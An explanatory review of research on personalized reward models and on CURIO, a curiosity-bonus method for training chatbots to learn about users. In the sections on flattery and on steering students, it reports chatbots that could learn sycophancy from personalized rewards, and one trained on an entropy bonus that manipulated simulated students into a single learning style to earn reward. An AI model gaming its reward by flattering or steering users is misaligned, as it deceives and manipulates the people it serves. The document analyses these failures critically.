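*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* checks its personas against the wrong user as well as the right one. Its method uses a language model to propose reasons for a user's choices, keep those that help predict the user's other choices, and write a persona from them. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each persona matched what a PRISM user had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest model tested, personas matched their own user 56% of the time and a random user about 46% of the time. The personas contain some personal information, but much of their content would suit almost anyone.

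### Other tests of VPL

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much users disagree. P-SOUPS has artificial users designed to have opposite tastes in things like style and level of expertise. In TL;DR, five human annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people. The table shows accuracy with the most training data.

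| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Comparisons where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| One reward model for everyone | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| VPL | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Separate reward model per user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Shared model with a learned vector per user | 86% | 68% | 88% |

VPL beat the single reward model only on P-SOUPS, where users disagree about everything, as they did in the two-type data from 2024. On Personal-LLM, VPL's accuracy equalled the single model's to two decimal places for all eight users. For the user furthest from the majority, both scored 35%, while a separate model for that user reached 71%. A collapsed encoder would produce these matching accuracies, but Dong and colleagues didn't inspect it.

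The comparison is somewhat unfair to VPL. The two methods at the bottom of the table learn from large amounts of data about existing users, while VPL is designed to adapt to a new user after a few choices. Dong and colleagues also ran a test with new users, but they didn't include VPL.

The comparison in SynthesizeMe has the opposite problem, because the unpersonalized model had more data. On comparisons from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, VPL scored between 55% and 58%, while an ordinary reward model scored 62% to 69%. But the ordinary model trained on the full datasets, and VPL trained only on a filtered subset with enough choices per user, so the gap is better evidence about the value of data than about personalization. Adding personas to the ordinary model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

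Collapse also occurs in robot control, where VPL had its clearest early successes. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues observed it in tasks with large state spaces and long sequences of actions in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). They also object that VPL needs data showing which choices came from the same person, and a fixed number of answers from each new user. The second objection doesn't hold for VPL's language version, which accepted two to eight answers.

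Kalra and colleagues' alternative takes each comparison in the training data and subtracts the embedding of the rejected behaviour from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's reward is a weighted mix of these directions, with weights based on a few of the user's answers. They report that this method predicts choices better than VPL and takes much less compute to train. Like VPL, it uses a few answers to place a person among possibilities learned from many people, but it has no user encoder that could collapse.

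### Safety and flattery

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe and correct answers, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. However, judging by their averages, the losses seem to come from fine-tuning on these preferences, not from personalization. On P-SOUPS, the safety score fell from 92% to 82% with a separate model per user, but to 70% with one model for everyone. Reasoning fell from 84% to 77% with separate models and to 58% with the shared one. Separate models also kept higher safety and reasoning scores on the other two datasets. They didn't run the safety tests on VPL.

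Flattery is harder to detect because a reward model can become more accurate by favoring it. If a user tends to pick answers that agree with them, a reward model that scores agreement highly predicts their choices correctly, and a chatbot trained on those scores will learn to agree. SynthesizeMe warns that personalization could amplify sycophancy in this way and recommends separately checking responses against fixed ethical principles. Readable summaries may help a little, since they let users see what the system has concluded about them, and Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit theirs. None of these comparisons measured sycophancy.

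Poddar and colleagues based their proposal, which exempts some topics from personalization, on Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles for a model to follow. The proposal could work against malicious users, at least on dangerous subjects the designer anticipates. It is less suited to preventing flattery, which can occur in feedback on a poem or a business plan as easily as in a discussion of politics.

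They also suggest using the encoder's distribution to detect rare preferences, which might reveal a malicious user. But people with harmless minority tastes would look rare too, and pooled reward models serve them worst. A collapsed encoder couldn't be used to detect either kind of user.

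## Training a chatbot to find out what its user wants

VPL and PLUS need some of a person's past choices before they can personalize. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement by training a chatbot to learn about the user during the conversation. They call the method CURIO, short for Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective. Yanming Wan and Jiaxing Wu contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and Wan worked on it during an internship at Google DeepMind.

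Ordinary RLHF for conversations gives the chatbot a single reward at the end. Wan and colleagues see two problems with this. A question in the second turn may be the reason the last turn went well, but the final reward gives the chatbot little sign of that. Also, if most users in training belong to one group, the chatbot can get a decent average reward by serving that group, so it has little reason to explore what the others want. After every turn, CURIO adds an intrinsic reward, which is extra reward for gaining information.

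### How the bonus works

Training involves four language models. The first is the chatbot, called the policy. A second plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, called the user model, uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to each user type on a fixed list after every turn. The developer gives the simulated user a type, u*, and hides it from the chatbot. According to *deepmind curio*, a review on Andrew Silva's website, the user model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and the other three were 2-billion-parameter versions.

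Call the user model's probabilities after turn t its belief, b_t. Wan and colleagues consider three main ways to score a belief:

- accuracy, b(u*), the probability of the true type
- log-accuracy, log b(u*)
- negative entropy, Σ b(u) log b(u), which rises as the belief concentrates on any one type

The chatbot's reward at each turn can be either the score itself or the change in the score. If Φ is the score, the change is γΦ(b_{t+1}) − Φ(b_t), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Wan and colleagues set γ to 0.95.

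Suppose there are two types of user. The belief in the user's true type starts at 0.5, stays there after the first turn, then rises to 0.9 after the second and 0.95 after the third, where it remains. Ignoring the discount, rewarding the change in accuracy gives 0, 0.4 and 0.05 for these turns, and nothing afterward. Rewarding the level of accuracy, measured from the 0.5 that a blind guess would get, gives 0, 0.4 and 0.45, and then another 0.45 for every further turn. After ten turns, the totals are 0.45 for the first scheme and 4.0 for the second. A chatbot trained on the level therefore gets more reward by continuing the conversation after it has nothing left to learn.

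Entropy has a different flaw, which is that it gives the same reward for a belief of 0.95 in the wrong type as for 0.95 in the right one. A chatbot could therefore earn the reward by making every user look like the same type. The table compares this strategy with honest identification, again without the discount, for two equally common types and a final belief of 0.95.

| Average total reward for the change in | Each user identified correctly | Every user made to look like type 1 |
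|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy | 0.64 | −0.83 |
| Negative entropy | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Plain accuracy gives the bad strategy an average reward of zero, because the gains on type 1 cancel the losses on type 2. If 70% of users are type 1, the average reward rises to 0.18. Log-accuracy still penalizes the strategy in that case, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability of the true type approaches zero. In theory, log-accuracy is therefore the safest of the three.

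### Whether the bonus changes the goal

Rewarding the change has a well-known justification called potential-based reward shaping. Under certain conditions, adding γΦ(b_{t+1}) − Φ(b_t) to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best, so the bonus can only affect how quickly training finds that policy. In a July 2025 thread, Wan, posting as yanmingwan.bsky.social (2025), said that such rewards don't affect optimality and hypothesized that they speed up training.

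Wan and colleagues state the theorem for an endless discounted sum, while their conversations last at most ten turns. This matters. Over T turns nearly everything cancels, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^T Φ(b_T) − Φ(b_0)

The chatbot can't influence the starting score, Φ(b_0). The other term is the final score multiplied by γ^T, which shrinks to zero in an endless conversation, provided Φ stays bounded. But with γ = 0.95, about 60% of the final score still counts after ten turns, and the chatbot can influence that score.

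For instance, suppose one lesson ignores the student's tastes, scores 0.8 for quality and leaves the belief at 0.5. Another gets the student to reveal them, scores 0.7 and ends with a belief of 0.95. If both rewards carry equal weight and the quality scores already include any discount, the second lesson's accuracy bonus is larger by 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, which outweighs its 0.1 shortfall in quality.

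The algebra also suggests fixing this by setting Φ to zero once the conversation ends. The last turn's reward then offsets whatever the chatbot has accumulated. In the undiscounted example, a fourth and final turn would give a reward of −0.95, and the total would be −0.5 regardless of what the chatbot had done. Without some such condition on the last step, the theorem doesn't apply to short conversations.

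This matters less when the main reward already depends on understanding the user, because the bonus then mostly encourages the same behavior. In Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment, though, the main reward took no account of the student's type. A bonus that left the best policy unchanged would have given the teacher no new reason to match its style to the student, except where a tailored lesson also looked like a better lesson. The gains in personalization there probably came partly from a changed goal. The developers wanted that goal, so this is no objection to using the bonus, but someone has to choose the bonus's weight, which determines how much quality the chatbot will give up for personalization.

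### Recommending exercise

In the first experiment, the chatbot is a health adviser. It talks with a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. It earns the main reward only if that strategy is the one that fits the user's profile.

Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot made the right recommendation 54% of the time. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised the figure to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%. These figures come from the revised version of July 2025. The 88% in the first version, from April, was the score of a scripted agent, so it is not evidence of whether the training worked.

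The ordinary chatbot also did noticeably worse with new users than with those in its training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorized links between superficial details and particular strategies. The gap was smaller for CURIO's chatbots, perhaps because they had learned to ask questions that distinguish types of user. Jaques describes this as learning how to learn about the user.

Even the entropy bonus did well here, at about 84%, because the main reward offsets its flaw. A chatbot that makes the user look like the wrong type will tend to recommend the wrong exercise and lose the reward at the end.

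### Teaching two kinds of student

The second experiment uses Education Dialogue, an existing dataset in which a language model teaches a topic to a simulated student. Some students prefer to learn through stories and others through hands-on activities. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared conversations from two teachers and judged which conversation better suited the student's true preference and which was better overall. The table shows how often the CURIO teacher beat the one trained with ordinary multi-turn RLHF.

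| Reward for the change in | Personalization, April | Personalization, July | Quality, April | Quality, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.25% | 57.28% | 40.25% | 28.16% |
| Log-accuracy | 74% | 75.95% | 57.5% | 54.43% |

The results for log-accuracy held up between the two versions of the paper. Plain accuracy lost most of its lead on personalization, and its conversations were worse than the baseline's in both versions. The arithmetic of steering users toward one type would also favour log-accuracy, but the experiment can't show that this explains the results.

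The July percentages are consistent with samples of 103 and 79 comparisons, or multiples of those numbers. If the samples were that small, 57% and 54% are both within the margin of error of an even split, and log-accuracy's win on personalization is the only clear one in July.

Log-accuracy's win on quality, if real, is surprising. According to yanmingwan.bsky.social, the baseline trained for conversation quality with exactly the prompt that the judge later used, so it should have been hard to beat. It may have been easier to beat than a good teacher because it had learned to exploit its reward model. Wan and colleagues found that it had converged on a blended style it called "role-playing video", which no student had asked for but which scored spuriously high.

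### Steering the student

The entropy bonus failed badly in the teaching task. In the April results, the teacher trained on it won 0.5% of comparisons with one type of student and 96% with the other, because it pushed everyone toward one style. Its average of about 48% makes it look about as good as the baseline. Wan and colleagues give the example of a teacher who insists on hands-on work when a student asks for stories, and they call this "controlling behavior".

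This probably happens because the user model's input includes the teacher's lines as well as the student's. If the teacher sets up a hands-on activity and the student joins in, the conversation looks like one with a hands-on student, and the entropy falls. The simulated students made this easier because they tended to agree with whatever the teacher suggested, according to the reviewer in *deepmind curio*, who looked through the sample conversations.

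The same mechanism may explain why the accuracy bonuses improved the teaching. In principle they reward only knowing the student's type, so a teacher could ask about it in the first turn and then ignore the answer. But if teaching in the right style also makes the user model more confident in the right type, the bonuses reward adapting too.

Wan and colleagues call the accuracy rewards "grounded" because they use the user's true type. They report that grounding resolves the problem, which is plausible in a simulation because the developer fixes the type beforehand, so a teacher that talks a story-lover into hands-on work loses reward.

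With real people, the developer would need a way to learn each user's true type. A survey before the conversation would work, but it would bring back some of the trouble that CURIO was designed to avoid. Inferring the type from what users say or do at the end would be easier, but a chatbot that had changed someone's preferences would then be fully rewarded for predicting the new ones.

The survey would be needed only during training. After that, the chatbot talks to people without using the user model or the label. The reviewer is right that the method falls short of its stated aim of doing without labelled preferences, but new users would still benefit from it.

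### Real users

Both experiments used language models in place of people. A simulated user answers every question patiently and always has a type from the list. Real people get bored, change their minds, or want stories for history but exercises for algebra. The reviewer also objects that the method assumes fixed preferences. Because the probabilities on the fixed list must add up to 1, the user model cannot represent someone who fits none of the types, and an entropy bonus would reward the chatbot for forcing that person into one of them.

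Better simulations may help with some of this. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose first author is CURIO co-author Marwa Abdulhai, uses reinforcement learning to train simulated patients, students and chat partners not to contradict themselves, which reduced inconsistency by over 55%. A simulated student who keeps the same tastes throughout would be harder to steer, and the label u* would stay correct for longer. But consistency is only one part of realism, and real people aren't always consistent.

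For *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) ran a web-based health coach with seven people, who rated 280 of its turns. They estimated from these records that heavy use of software tools with everyone would raise the average rating but harm some users, especially those who knew little about health and were very confident in themselves. In a separate simulation with hidden user types, a small bonus for gaining information early in the conversation helped the coach identify traits sooner and reach more goals. This result independently supports the idea behind CURIO, but the seven real users did not use a coach trained with the bonus.

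The reward formulas should take more account of privacy. A question about a medical condition and one about a favourite sport receive the same bonus if they raise the user model's accuracy equally. The formulas include no penalty for intrusiveness, although an exercise adviser could ask about many sensitive subjects. A developer could penalise sensitive questions, or reward the chatbot for accepting a refusal and giving sensible general advice.

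### Working out which turns mattered

By 2026 some researchers were trying to get chatbots to ask useful questions without relying on a list of user types. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that existing turn-by-turn rewards depend on restrictive assumptions about the task. One of their examples is a method that, like CURIO, tracks how likely the user is to belong to each of several categories. Their method, ITPO, starts from the final outcome and learns how much each turn contributed to it.

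ITPO trains a second language model alongside the chatbot and uses it to score each response. The score is the sum of β log(π_φ / π_ref) over the response's tokens, where π_φ is the probability the second model gives each token, π_ref is the probability a frozen reference model gives it, and β sets the scale. Training adjusts the second model so that the total score over all turns predicts how well the conversation turned out. As a result, the kinds of responses that tend to lead to success get higher scores.

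A normalized version converts each turn's score into a share of the outcome. If three turns score 2, 0 and 0, and the temperature is 1, the shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. For an outcome of 0.8, the rewards are then roughly 0.63, 0.09 and 0.09. The shares always sum to 1, so the rewards sum to the outcome however short the conversation is. No leftover bonus can change the goal, so this version avoids CURIO's difficulty with the last turn. Wang and colleagues don't discount later turns.

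Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on maths tutoring, document writing and medical consultations. It consistently did better than giving every turn the same final reward or asking another language model to divide up the credit. In one tutoring conversation, the chatbot's first response ranked highest from the twentieth training step onward. The researchers take this as a sign that resolving ambiguity early is important. The developers had not written any bonus for asking questions.

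These users were simulated too, by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The information they withhold from the chatbot is also mostly factual, such as the rest of a maths problem or another symptom, and two students with the same problem need the same answer. The writing task is closer to personal preference because the simulated user has a particular finished article in mind. But the score measures how much the draft's wording overlaps with that article's, and a real user might well prefer a draft with little overlap.
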